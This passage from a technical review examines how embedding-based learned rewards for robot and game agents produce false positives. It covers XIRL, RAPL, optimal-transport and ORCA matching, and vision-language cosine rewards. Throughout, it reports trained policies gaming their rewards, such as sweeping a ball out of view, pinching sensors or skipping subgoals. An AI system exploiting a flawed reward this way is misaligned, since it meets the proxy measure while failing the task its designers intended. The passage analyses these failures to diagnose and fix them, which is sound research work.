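| XIRL, successful runs only | successful runs | 84% | consistently pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL, mixed runs | known goal states | 75% | got no block close to the zone |
| Goal classifier | known goal states | 76% | poor |
| X-RLHF | 5,000 comparisons | 85% | best of the methods using mixed runs |
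| XTriplets | 128,000 sampled triplets, known goal states | 67% | poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | about 600 quality ratings, known goal states | 71% | slightly below X-RLHF |

Of the repairs, only X-RLHF and XIRL-Buckets worked. Both scored noticeably lower than XIRL trained on successful runs, which outperformed the true reward. Mattson and colleagues plotted the policies' scores as curves without giving final values, so they published no figure for the gap between the repairs and the true reward.

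Ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of policy performance here. XIRL on mixed runs ordered more pairs correctly than XIRL-Buckets, but its policy failed completely. Mattson and colleagues point out that a reward can rank most recordings well and still give wrong values to a small, critical set of states. A policy trained on that reward may go to exactly those states.

They also plotted the rewards along one failed recording. The reward from XIRL trained on mixed runs still spiked, which they attribute to TCC embedding the final frames of failed and successful runs close together. This suggests that the reward can mistake failure for success. But they did not report the learned rewards that the failed policies received, so the claim that those policies exploited the encoder is still an inference.

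### A correct encoder with the wrong goal

Mattson and colleagues computed the goal embedding from known goal states, so XIRL's collapse on mixed runs does not show the effect of a bad average. They argued that failed runs would make the average unreliable but did not test this. A simple calculation supports their argument.

Suppose an encoder measures progress perfectly, from 0 for an untouched object to 1 for a finished task. Successful runs end at 1, failed runs end at 0, and 60% of the runs succeed. The goal embedding is then

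g = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

With κ = 1, a state at 0.6 receives a reward of −(0.6 − 0.6)² = 0, while the finished task receives −(1 − 0.6)² = −0.16. The agent gets this reward at every step, so the optimal policy pushes the object 60% of the way and leaves it there until the episode ends. The agent stops short because the reference is wrong, not because of the encoder, which gives the unfinished and finished states different embeddings. Changing κ would rescale the rewards without moving their maximum.

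If a share p of the runs succeed, finishing earns −(1 − p)² and doing nothing earns −p². If fewer than half the runs succeed, an agent that never touches the object therefore earns more than one that finishes. In Mattson and colleagues' data, equal numbers of runs end with zero, one, two and three blocks in the zone. An encoder that perfectly measured the fraction of blocks in the zone would place these endings at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which average 0.5. Doing nothing and finishing would then both earn −0.25, while stopping after one or two blocks would earn about −0.03.

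Defences aimed at the encoder would not solve this problem. Every successful run passes through 0.6 on its way to 1, so the state appears often in the demonstrations and a decoder could reconstruct it accurately. An ensemble of accurate encoders would give it consistent rewards, and retraining the encoder would not change the average. The direct fix is to average only endings that someone has confirmed as successful. Replacing the mean with the median, which is 1 in this example, would also work as long as most runs succeed.

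However, *TimeRewarder* (2025) warns that if the failures are discarded, a reward model trained only on successful demonstrations may give too much reward to the failures a policy produces during training. *TW-CRL* (2025) keeps both kinds of run and assumes that later states are more likely to be goals in a successful run and traps in a failed one. It therefore treats the end of a failed run as something to avoid rather than averaging it into the goal.

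Averaging causes a related problem for programs that estimate progress from video. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a frame could belong to two stages of a task, the average of the two estimates may match neither. Their program keeps several candidate values and uses the one closest to its previous estimate. They also labelled errors frame by frame in 3,156 robot recordings. During an error such as a dropped object, the progress value used for training falls, even though the robot later recovers. All of these runs eventually succeed.

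### Reshaping the embedding with human comparisons

Human feedback can also change what the encoder preserves. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, introduced a method called RAPL, the model for XTriplets. A person ranks three videos, A above B above C, and training adjusts the encoder so that A lies closer to B than to C. For a distance d between embedded videos, the model's probability of the person's ranking is

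P = exp(−d(A, B)) / [exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C))].

Training raises this probability over all the ranked triplets. If B and C differ mainly in something the encoder ignores, the two distances are similar and P is close to one half. Training can then raise P by making the encoder represent that difference. RAPL measures d by optimal transport, and its reward matches the agent's video to an expert's in a similar way.

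The experiments involved preferences about how to do a task. In one version of X-MAGICAL, the agent had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden area. In another, it had to push two objects together instead of one at a time. In selected recordings, Tian and colleagues found that XIRL's TCC reward rose as the objects approached the goal, even when the agent broke these rules. If the rules are part of the task, those rising rewards are false positives.

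With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL matched the success rate of the true reward, about 80% on the avoidance task and 60% on the grouping task. For a simulated robot arm that had to group objects, it reached about 70%, while the other learned rewards stayed at or below about 10%. One of them combined a TCC encoder with optimal transport. Tian and colleagues say it failed because its reward encourages pushing a single object forward, which makes the image look more like the goal. They did not plot the learned reward of those policies, so it is unclear how far the policies exploited this. When they removed the grouping preference from the X-MAGICAL task, TCC and RAPL had similar final success rates.

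Mattson and colleagues' triplet method failed, while direct reward prediction worked. Tian and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the robot arm, where their direct predictor failed. The amount of feedback may explain part of the difference, since Tian and colleagues gave the direct predictor 150 triplets and Mattson and colleagues gave theirs 5,000 comparisons. Doubling the feedback to 300 triplets improved Tian and colleagues' predictor, but it remained far behind RAPL. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixed data, or using Euclidean distance instead of optimal transport, hurt their triplet method.

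Both studies used the true reward to simulate the human, so the simulated human never made a mistake. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then tested RAPL on a real robot arm with 20 rankings per task from a real user. In 15 test arrangements, the rate at which the robot behaved as the user wanted rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for picking up a cup by its handle, from 0.2 to 0.5 for placing a fork in a bowl, and from 0.4 to 0.7 for lifting a bag of chips by its edge. A TCC encoder with the same matching rule reached 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 on the same tasks.

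The researchers used RAPL to rank behaviours sampled from the robot's original policy, then trained the new policy on 200 of those rankings. This was a less demanding test of the reward than reinforcement learning, because the training never searched for new behaviour that would score highly.

### What nobody has compared

Feedback corrects the encoder only where the recordings show the difference that matters. The original encoder, z = (x + y)/√2, has a false positive at (2,0). Suppose a person ranks three final states from best to worst: (1,1), where the task is done; (0.5, 0.5), where the object is halfway; and (1,0), where only the gripper has moved. The original encoder places the last two equally far from the finished state, so P is one half for that pair, an error that training can correct.

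An encoder that gives the object twice the weight of the gripper, z = 0.5x + y, gets this ranking right. The finished state has z = 1.5, and the halfway state is 0.75 away from it, while the gripper-only state is 1 away. But a gripper that travels alone to position 3 also has z = 1.5 and earns the full reward, so the comparison has only moved the false positive from (2,0) to (3,0). If no recording shows the gripper going that far, nobody will be asked about that state.

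The effect of feedback also depends on which layers of the network it can change. In their simulations, Tian and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of a pretrained image network, so if the earlier layers had discarded the position of a small object, no number of rankings could have restored it.

The direct approach has the same gap. Mattson and colleagues found that X-RLHF policies tried to push as many blocks as possible into the zone at once, and that the learned reward offered little for continuing after two blocks. They suggested collecting more comparisons during training so that people could judge the behaviour the policy had learned. Neither they nor Tian and colleagues tried this.

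## Optimal-transport matching: the right frames in the wrong order

RAPL's reward uses optimal transport, which pairs the frames of two videos so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible. The standard version ignores the order of the frames, so an agent that passes through the expert's states in reverse can earn the full reward, even if the encoder gives every state a distinct embedding.

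*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives counterexamples to this reward and to two alternatives that take time into account. It then proposes ORCA (Ordered Coverage Alignment), a reward that depends on the order in which the agent reaches the expert's frames.

### How matched frames become a reward

Suppose a rollout has n frames, o₁ to oₙ, and the expert's video has T frames, e₁ to e_T. The encoder embeds every frame, and d(oᵢ, eⱼ) is the distance between two embeddings, usually one minus their cosine similarity. Optimal transport chooses a matching matrix μ, whose entry μ(i, j) is the weight connecting rollout frame i to expert frame j. The best matrix, μ*, minimizes

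Σᵢ Σⱼ d(oᵢ, eⱼ) μ(i, j), with Σⱼ μ(i, j) = 1/n for every i and Σᵢ μ(i, j) = 1/T for every j.

The two conditions give all rollout frames equal weight and all expert frames equal weight. Without them, the agent could match its whole rollout to whichever expert frame was easiest to imitate. Each step then receives its share of the cost as a negative reward:

rᵢ = −Σⱼ d(oᵢ, eⱼ) μ*(i, j).

Implementations often add an entropy term, which spreads the weight over more pairs and makes the matrix easier to compute.

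This reward tolerates small differences in timing. Guzey, Dai and colleagues explain in *See to Touch* (2023) that a robot that repeats its first frame and then runs one step behind the expert loses only a little reward, because each of its frames still closely matches a neighboring expert frame.

A step's reward also depends on the rest of the rollout. Suppose the expert's frames are A, A, B. In the rollout A, A, B, the first step gets no penalty. In the rollout A, A, A, one third of the weight must be matched to B, and part of the resulting penalty can fall on the first step, even though the agent did the same thing there. Fu, Zhang and colleagues warn that such shifting rewards can make training less stable (*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, 2024). *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) lists this problem and the disregard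 for frame order as the method's two drawbacks.

### Three counterexamples

The formula does not include the time at which a frame occurs. Shuffling the rollout only shuffles the rows of the matrix, so the total reward stays the same. In Huey and colleagues' example, an agent on a grid should visit several cells clockwise, but a rollout that visits them counter-clockwise receives the same reward. In a smaller example from Fu and colleagues, the expert's frames are again A, A, B, and the rollout A, B, A earns full reward although it ends where it began. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares this to checking that two trajectories have similar ingredients without checking their sequence.

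Dynamic time warping does respect order. It matches the first frames of the two videos, matches the last frames, and never moves backwards in time between them. However, it drops the equal weights, so any number of rollout frames can match the same expert frame. Huey and colleagues showed that an agent can therefore stall at an intermediate subgoal and earn as much as one that finishes.

TemporalOT, Fu and colleagues' method, keeps the equal weights but only allows matches between frames at nearby time steps. It also averages each distance over a few consecutive frames to reduce noise. Fu and colleagues assume that the agent moves at about the expert's speed. Huey and colleagues showed that if the agent can't match that speed, TemporalOT can favour a slow rollout that never finishes over an efficient one that does.

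One example can show both the stalling and the slowness. An agent has six frames to get from position 0 to position 4 and moves at most one position between frames. The expert's video has three frames, at positions 0, 1 and 4, so the expert speeds up after the second frame. The encoder is perfect, and d is the true distance between positions. TemporalOT uses its narrowest window, which matches each expert frame to two consecutive rollout frames. The table gives the total rewards for three rollouts, including those under ORCA, which the next part explains.

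| Rollout | Reaches 4 | Dynamic time warping | TemporalOT | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | yes | −2 | −0.67 | 2.56 |
| Stalling: 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | no | −2 | −1.00 | 0.34 |
| Slow: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | no | −2 | −0.50 | 0.62 |

With dynamic time warping, the stalling agent waits at position 1 without penalty until the end, when its last frame has to match the expert's. The steady agent receives the same total penalty for passing through positions 2 and 3, which are missing from the video. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which favors stalling because its penalty comes later. With a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step of delay, the penalty is 1.18 for stalling and 1.54 for steady progress.

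TemporalOT gives the highest reward to the slow agent. Each expert frame has a third of the weight, so the reward is highest when an agent spends a third of its time at each one. The slow agent does this and runs out of time at position 3. Plain optimal transport gives the same three totals because it uses the same equal weights, which cause the problem.

### ORCA's reward for ordered coverage

ORCA treats every expert frame as a subgoal and estimates whether the agent has reached them all in order. It first turns each distance into a match probability, P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(oₜ, eⱼ)), where λ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. C(t, j) is then the probability that the agent has covered subgoals 1 to j in the correct order by step t:

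C(t, j) = max{ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }.

The first term preserves coverage that the agent has already achieved. The second multiplies the coverage of the earlier subgoals by how well the current frame matches subgoal j. For the first subgoal, C(t, 1) is the best match so far. The reward at step t is

C(t, T−1) · P(t, T),

where T is the last frame of the demonstration. Huey and colleagues did not use C(t, T) itself because the maximum would keep it high after the agent had left the final subgoal.

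For example, suppose there are three subgoals, A, B and C, and each has a match probability of 1 with its correct frame and 0.1 with either of the others.

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| C, B, A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the reversed rollout, the agent starts at C, which matches the final subgoal perfectly. But its coverage of A and then B is only 0.1 × 0.1, so it earns 0.01. At step 2 it is at B, and its coverage of the first two subgoals rises to 0.1, but its match with C falls to 0.1. It covers A at step 3, too late to help. Optimal transport assigns both rollouts a cost of zero, since each of their frames has an exact counterpart in the expert's video.

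Huey and colleagues proved two propositions about ORCA. First, if two rollouts are identical except that one reaches a subgoal before the next one and the other misses it, the first rollout earns more reward. Second, if two rollouts are identical until one moves closer to the next subgoal than ever before while the other stays put, the one that moves earns more. Because these results only compare rollouts that differ in one respect, they do not rule out a policy that skips a subgoal to save time.

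Suppose the agent skips B, but the encoder still gives B a match of 0.8, perhaps because the robot's arm passed close to the right pose. In a ten-step episode, an agent that skips B and reaches C at step 2 earns 0.8 for each of the last nine steps, or 7.2. An agent that does B properly and reaches C at step 5 earns 6 over the last six steps, plus less than 0.4 before then. The optimal policy under this reward therefore skips B.

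*TimeRewarder* objects that ORCA lets an agent skip frames without penalty, since one rollout frame can cover several similar subgoals, and that small mismatches accumulate in a long video because ORCA multiplies probabilities. If 99 subgoals each match at 0.98, their joint coverage is only 0.14. Multiplication also explains why, as Huey and colleagues acknowledge, the policy will fail if the video contains a subgoal the agent can't reach.

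### Training on one misaligned video

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-world tasks, using one expert video for each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and sped up the rest by five to ten times. The frozen encoder was a ResNet-50 network pretrained on photographs. The policies trained for one million steps. They received as input the exact simulator state and the share of the episode that had passed, but their rewards were computed from images. ORCA policies trained on the TemporalOT reward for the first half of the steps and on the ORCA reward for the second half.

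In four further tasks, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing while raising its left arm, raising its right arm, spreading both arms or lowering both. Each video consisted of ten rendered poses between the starting and final positions, and training took two million steps. The humanoid policies also received a separate reward for staying upright.

The returns below count the steps at which the task was done. The Meta-world figures are fractions of the expert's return, averaged over ten tasks, and the humanoid figures are steps out of 120, averaged over four tasks. "Threshold" is a rule that moves to the next subgoal whenever the similarity to the current one passes a fixed value.

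| Reward | Meta-world, misaligned | Meta-world, aligned | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.67 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.10 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| Threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.40 |
| RoboCLIP | failed on all tasks | 0.05 | 11.94 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.68 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.28 |

The paper mainly compares its method with TemporalOT, which scored 0.11 against the method's 0.50 in Meta-world and 6.55 against 43.3 on the humanoid tasks. It describes the humanoid result as a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method. But plain optimal transport scored 14.67 on the same tasks, so the improvement is about threefold. In Meta-world, the simple threshold rule beat all three frame-matching methods on misaligned videos.

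With aligned videos, optimal transport came fairly close to ORCA despite ignoring order, and it slightly outscored TemporalOT. This is possibly because many of these tasks give a robot little opportunity to do things in the wrong order, since a door, for example, can't appear open until the robot has opened it.

Counting successful steps also favours fast policies. Fu and colleagues, who checked only whether the task was done at the last step, reported 94.4% success for TemporalOT on a basketball task. Huey and colleagues, who counted successful steps, reported a return of 0.08 for TemporalOT on the same task with an aligned video. They used one video instead of two, which could explain the gap, but so could a policy that succeeds only near the end of each episode.

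TemporalOT performed worse in both studies when the speed of the videos changed. When Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball videos, its success rate fell from 94.4% to 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple speed and 43.8% at quadruple speed. They suggest that the faster videos leave out important frames. Huey and colleagues changed the speed of random segments in three tasks and found that TemporalOT's performance fell at every level of misalignment. ORCA performed better throughout, though slowed-down videos hurt ORCA more than sped-up ones.

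Pretraining on TemporalOT helped ORCA when TemporalOT itself worked. It raised ORCA's average from 0.33 to 0.57 on aligned videos and made almost no difference on misaligned ones. On the humanoid tasks, where TemporalOT nearly always failed, pretraining lowered the average from 62.7 to 43.3 because it left only half of the training steps for ORCA's better reward.

### What the trained policies did

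Huey and colleagues built their grid counterexamples by hand, but Liu, Dong and colleagues saw a policy exploit an optimal-transport reward during training in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023). They used a frozen ResNet-50 and ten expert videos to train a simulated arm to pick up a basketball and put it in a basket. The policy usually learned instead to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and then move the empty gripper to the basket.

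The same agent sometimes lifted the ball while exploring, but soon dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. Those rollouts earned more than the sweeping policy in the first steps and much less afterwards, so the learning algorithm assigned a lower value to lifting than to sweeping. When Liu and colleagues used only the early part of the videos as the reference, the agent quickly learned to grasp the ball. The agent was therefore able to learn the grasp, but the reward for later frames had discouraged it. This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the BootIfOL and RoboCLIP studies offer, because Liu and colleagues compared the learned rewards of the failed policy with those of more promising behaviour.

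In this failure, though, the empty gripper follows the expert's path in the correct order. Its frames resemble the expert's closely enough to earn reward without the ball, so the wrong order is not the cause. This is the same kind of false positive as the gripper that leaves its object behind. An order-sensitive reward would prevent it only if the encoder detected the missing ball. ORCA's return on the basketball task was 0.01 with a misaligned video and 0.00 with an aligned one.

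Liu and colleagues adjusted the discount factor and left the reward unchanged. Their method estimates how many initial steps, k, the agent can already follow, and sets the discount factor to 0.2^(1/k). Any reward after step k then counts for at most a fifth of its value. The factor is about 0.85 when k is 10 and 0.98 when k is 100, so later rewards count for more as the agent improves. The method had the best final success rate on seven of nine Meta-world tasks.

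Fu and colleagues' results support the diagnosis. With plain optimal transport, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raised success on the basketball task from 0% to 76.6%. But a shorter horizon doesn't help on every task, as the same change reduced success at opening a window from 54.0% to 22.4%. It also leaves the false positive in the reward, so any agent that looks far enough ahead can still exploit it.

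Huey and colleagues found that trained policies also showed the failures they had constructed. On a task that requires picking up a stick and pushing a bottle with it, optimal transport matched late expert frames to early rollout frames, and early expert frames to late ones. A policy trained with dynamic time warping got stuck partway through pulling a lever. A TemporalOT policy opened a door so slowly that the episode ended before it finished. These are individual examples and do not show how often each failure occurred.

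ORCA also failed on the stick task when the policy wasn't pretrained: the policy went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. Huey and colleagues explain that the arm started near the stick, so the policy could get partial credit for the early subgoals and high credit for the later ones. This is the shortcut in the ten-step example above. Pretraining on TemporalOT made the policy spend time on every subgoal, and the policy then learned to grasp the stick quickly under ORCA. The return on the misaligned video rose from 0.46 to 1.25, higher than the expert's.

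Guzey and colleagues encountered the ordering problem on a real robot hand, which learned six tasks, including unstacking bowls and opening a mint box. When they matched all the frames, a failed rollout and a successful one both received a reward of −11. The failed rollout had its good matches in the middle and the successful one had them at the end, but optimal transport counted them equally. The encoder also contributed, because the hand's pose in the failed rollout resembled the expert's even though the object was in a different place.

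Guzey and colleagues solved this by matching only the last ten frames of the rollout to the expert's final frame. Across 60 test runs, success rose from 30% to 73%. The change removes any check on the route, but these tasks did not need one. They also tried including touch readings in the reward, and some policies learned to pinch the fingers together to activate the sensors. This is another observed case of reward hacking, though the paper does not report the rewards those policies received.

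### The distance between frames

Every method in this section starts from a matrix of distances between embeddings, and a better matching rule can't restore information the encoder has discarded. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a TemporalOT policy was supposed to put a brown block in a hole, but the arm moved to the correct place without the block, whose colour was close to the table's. When Guzey and colleagues kept their matching rule but replaced their own encoder with one pretrained on photographs, average success on four tasks fell from 78% to 45%. Moving the camera by two centimetres without recording a new demonstration reduced success at unstacking bowls from nine runs in ten to six.

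For the humanoid, Huey and colleagues found that existing encoders were too noisy for any of the matching rules to work. They trained a network on 9,038 images to predict the positions of the robot's joints, and measured distance between the predictions. In one recording the robot fell over, but the training data had included few images like this, so the network predicted an upright pose and the rewards were high.

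To fix this, they trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the image embedding from which the network predicts the joints, and multiplied the reward by a confidence score based on the reconstruction error. The score is 1 when the error is below its average on the training images and shrinks as the error grows, falling to 0.14 at four standard deviations above the average. This corrected the rewards for the fall, but it would miss the false positive in the gripper example, as would any check on the embedding alone.

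*TimeRewarder* later compared these methods on Meta-world tasks whose starting positions varied much more than in earlier tests. Optimal transport did poorly and TemporalOT had almost no success. ORCA could outperform Liu and colleagues' method, but its results varied greatly between tasks. *TimeRewarder* argues that in the earlier tests the agent and expert started from nearly identical positions, so optimal transport could rely on superficial similarities between images.

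When ORCA policies failed in Huey and colleagues' misalignment tests, they followed the general motion of the video but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that their distance between frame embeddings responds more to the arm than to those details, so most subgoals look well covered. They list ORCA's dependence on a good distance as a limitation and suggest fine-tuning the encoder while the policy trains.

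## Cosine similarity: high scores for unfinished instructions

As with RoboCLIP, the reference for an embedding reward can be a sentence instead of a video. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing agents on a reward for matching written instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder". The reference was the embedding of an instruction, not of an expert's trajectory, although the researchers fine-tuned the encoders on expert trajectories labelled with instructions. The same kind of failure is possible here, because the agent's trajectory can be close to the reference in the embedding even when the agent hasn't done what the instruction asks.

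### From a sentence to a reward

A vision-language model has one encoder for images or video and another for text, and its training gives a picture and its description similar vectors. Write E(τ) for the embedding of the agent's recent trajectory and E(l) for the embedding of the instruction. The reward is their cosine similarity,

r = E(τ) · E(l) / (‖E(τ)‖ ‖E(l)‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths closes a loophole in RoboCLIP's scalar product, where a longer vector could earn more. It has no effect on which differences in behaviour change the vector's direction.

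The agents follow a list of instructions in order. In the standard scheme, reward for the current instruction accumulates up to a cap of 2.0, at which point the program treats the instruction as complete and moves on to the next. An agent with a perfect similarity of 1 reaches the cap in two steps, while an agent that hovers at 0.5 reaches it in four, provided 0.5 passes the model's minimum score.

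Huang and colleagues tested two reward models of this type. Pixl2R looks only at the latest frame, so it cannot register the order of events at all. ELLM- looks at several recent frames. The agents played three games in which the ordinary reward is rare:

- Montezuma's Revenge, with 97 hand-written instructions.
- A Minigrid task, in which the agent crosses a grid of rooms and touches objects in a set order.
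- Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with instructions that lead to mining a diamond.

For fine-tuning, the researchers had 80,000 pairs of trajectory and instruction for Minigrid and Crafter, but only about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge.

### Two faults and a test with altered pairs

Huang and colleagues call the first fault state entanglement. The instructions "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" lead to different outcomes, but they share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. An agent that takes the wrong pill can still earn most of the reward.

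The second fault, composition insensitivity, affects instructions with several parts. "Tidy the room before leaving" requires two actions in a fixed order, but an agent that only leaves, or leaves first, may still produce an embedding close to the instruction's. Going through the list of instructions in order does not help, because the missing or reordered step is inside a single instruction. Here the encoder loses the order, unlike in optimal transport, where the matching rule ignores it.

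To check for these faults, Huang and colleagues altered correct pairs of trajectory and instruction. They played trajectories backwards and negated instructions, for example by changing "do" to "do not do". They also joined two pairs, then swapped the two trajectories, swapped the two instructions, or deleted one of the four parts. In all three games, the altered pairs still received high similarity scores, even though the researchers had included similar altered pairs as negative examples during fine-tuning.

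Some altered pairs are better evidence than others. If the trajectory completes two instructions and the text mentions only the first, the agent has done what the text asks, so a high score is arguably correct. Negation reveals a weakness of the encoder, but an agent can't benefit from it unless its list contains a negative instruction. Reversed trajectories and missing steps are more relevant because a policy could produce both. All of these pairs were made by hand, so they show that false positives exist, but not that a policy would find them.

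The encoders looked much better on ordinary test pairs. With a fixed threshold for accepting a match, the best Crafter model had a precision of 0.98, so 98% of the pairs it accepted were correct. This precision and the model's recall of 0.97 are hard to reconcile with its reported F1 score of 0.85, since a single classifier's F1 score lies between its precision and its recall. Precision was 0.88 for the best Montezuma model and 0.73 for the best Minigrid model.

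Even a true precision of 0.98 would offer little protection during training. Suppose a model accepts every correct trajectory and 2% of incorrect ones. On a test set with 100 of each, its precision is 100/102, or 98%. In a game of 1,000 steps, of which only 5 complete an instruction, it accepts those 5 and about 20 others, so its precision falls to 20%, even before the policy has learned to seek out the errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, describes a further problem, which is that a learned reward can have a low error on its training distribution and still produce a policy that performs far below the best one. The paper attributes this mainly to distribution shift during policy optimization.

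### Where the agents collected their reward

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents in Montezuma's Revenge received the learned reward. The agents' goal was to take a key and leave the room, but they received reward across large areas of it, including when they fell off a cliff. Untrained agents also fall often, so those rewards alone would not show that the policy had learned to seek them. The researchers also observed that agents concentrated on the easiest rewarded behavior, such as moving in a particular direction, and neglected harder actions that depend on timing. This is reward hacking by trained policies, but the maps do not establish overoptimization because they do not show how reward and progress changed together during training.

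In games without a fixed camera, the researchers instead counted the steps between a reward and when the agent reached the goal. Many rewards were false positives because they came too early. In Minigrid, agents also often reached the goal without receiving the reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the game's abstract shapes, which look nothing like the photographs in the encoder's original training data.

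They then compared the learned rewards with DEIR, an exploration method that rewards the agent for new observations and uses no instructions. All agents used the same learning algorithm, PPO. The scores below combine each agent's success rates on the subtasks. The scale may differ between games, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
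|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Agents with a learned reward alone did worse than agents with no additional reward in every game, though the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R to DEIR reduced the score from 55.5 to 17.3. If the learned reward had only missed successes, DEIR should still have guided the agent about as well as before, so the learned reward must have misled the agent or drowned out DEIR's signal.

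Crafter is weaker evidence because the instructions were poor. For example, they did not mention what to do when a zombie attacks, and the researchers found that following them hurt the agent. Even a perfectly accurate reward for following those instructions might have lowered the score.

These results conflict with earlier studies in which similar rewards succeeded. Huang and colleagues explain that one earlier study of Montezuma's Revenge had tested individual subtasks instead of the full game, and that the original ELLM study had used a simplified version of Crafter with predefined sequences of actions. More broadly, Simon Roy, Samuel Barbeau and Christian Desrosiers find that vision-language reward models are hard to compare because studies use different training data, network designs and tests.

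### False positives against missed rewards

A false negative is a correct trajectory that earns no reward. To test whether false negatives or false positives do more harm, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder's rewards with rewards computed from the game's internal state, which let them control the errors. In one version, they removed a percentage of the correct rewards. In another, they kept the correct rewards and added a one-time reward of 0.1, a tenth of the correct amount, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives lowered the final score more.

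However, equal percentages of missed rewards and false positives can involve different amounts of error. Suppose a game has 20 subgoals worth 1 point each and 1,000 irrelevant states. Removing 10% of the correct rewards takes away 2 points at 2 subgoals, while adding a false reward of 0.1 to 10% of the irrelevant states adds 10 points across 100 states. The experiment shows that small false rewards can do serious damage, but not that one false positive is worse than one missed reward.

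Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and three simulated rewards. The perfect version rewarded the agent only for reaching the correct places in the correct order. The "near miss" version also gave a smaller reward anywhere within a fixed radius of those places. The "any order" version rewarded the agent for completing later instructions even if it had skipped earlier ones. RND is another exploration reward, given for reaching unfamiliar states. The learning score is the area under the learning curve, so faster learning raises it.

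| Agent | Learning score | Rooms solved |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | failed | 0% |
| PPO, perfect reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO and RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| PPO and RND, perfect reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| PPO and RND, near miss | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| PPO and RND, any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

With the near-miss reward, agents fell off cliffs more often, since a falling agent can pass close to a rewarded place. With the any-order reward, they kept trying to carry out the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. An agent that completed everything would still have earned the highest total, but most agents never did. The experiment clearly shows how composition insensitivity affects a trained policy, although the researchers wrote the fault into the reward instead of finding it in an encoder.

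Huang and colleagues treat PPO with RND as the extreme case of false negatives, because it receives no instruction reward. It solved every room, so they conclude that false positives are more harmful. That conclusion depends on RND, which gives the agent another way to find the goal, so missed rewards do little harm. Without RND, an agent that misses every instruction reward is plain PPO, which solved no rooms and did worse than either agent with false positives.

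Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, had already reported that rewarding trajectories that only partly match an instruction slows learning in Montezuma's Revenge. All three also worked on the later paper, so the two results are not independent. The 2023 paper extends the concern beyond cosine similarity by arguing that a trained yes-or-no classifier also gives some reward to partial matches, because gradient-based training produces smooth outputs.

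### The argument from overestimated value

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the asymmetry, which begins with why instructions should help. They compare learning from rare rewards to a random walk through the possible settings of the policy's network. A random walk takes about D² steps to cover a distance D. Correct rewards at five evenly spaced points divide the walk into five parts, which together take about 5 × (D/5)² = D²/5 steps.

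The analysis of incorrect rewards uses heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, a framework from Cheng and colleagues (2021). Let V*(s) be the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from state s. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, V* is smaller the more steps remain. A heuristic h(s) is an estimate of V*(s) that supplies extra reward along the way. An instruction reward acts as such an estimate, because completing an instruction suggests that the goal is closer. A false negative makes h too low, and a false positive makes it too high, because the agent still has to go back and carry out the instruction.

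Learning with the extra reward introduces a bias, which has the upper bound

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂).

γ is the discount factor, and β ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values reducing the heuristic's influence. B₁ adds up V* − h along the best policy's path, so it measures underestimation. B₂ adds up h − Ṽ* along the trained policy's own path, where Ṽ* is the best value available under the combined reward. Both sums discount later steps. An underestimate can raise B₁ only up to the total true value along the best path. An overestimate can raise B₂ and may also draw the policy toward more overestimated states, raising B₂ further. Huang and colleagues conclude that false negatives leave the bias bounded, while false positives can increase it without limit.

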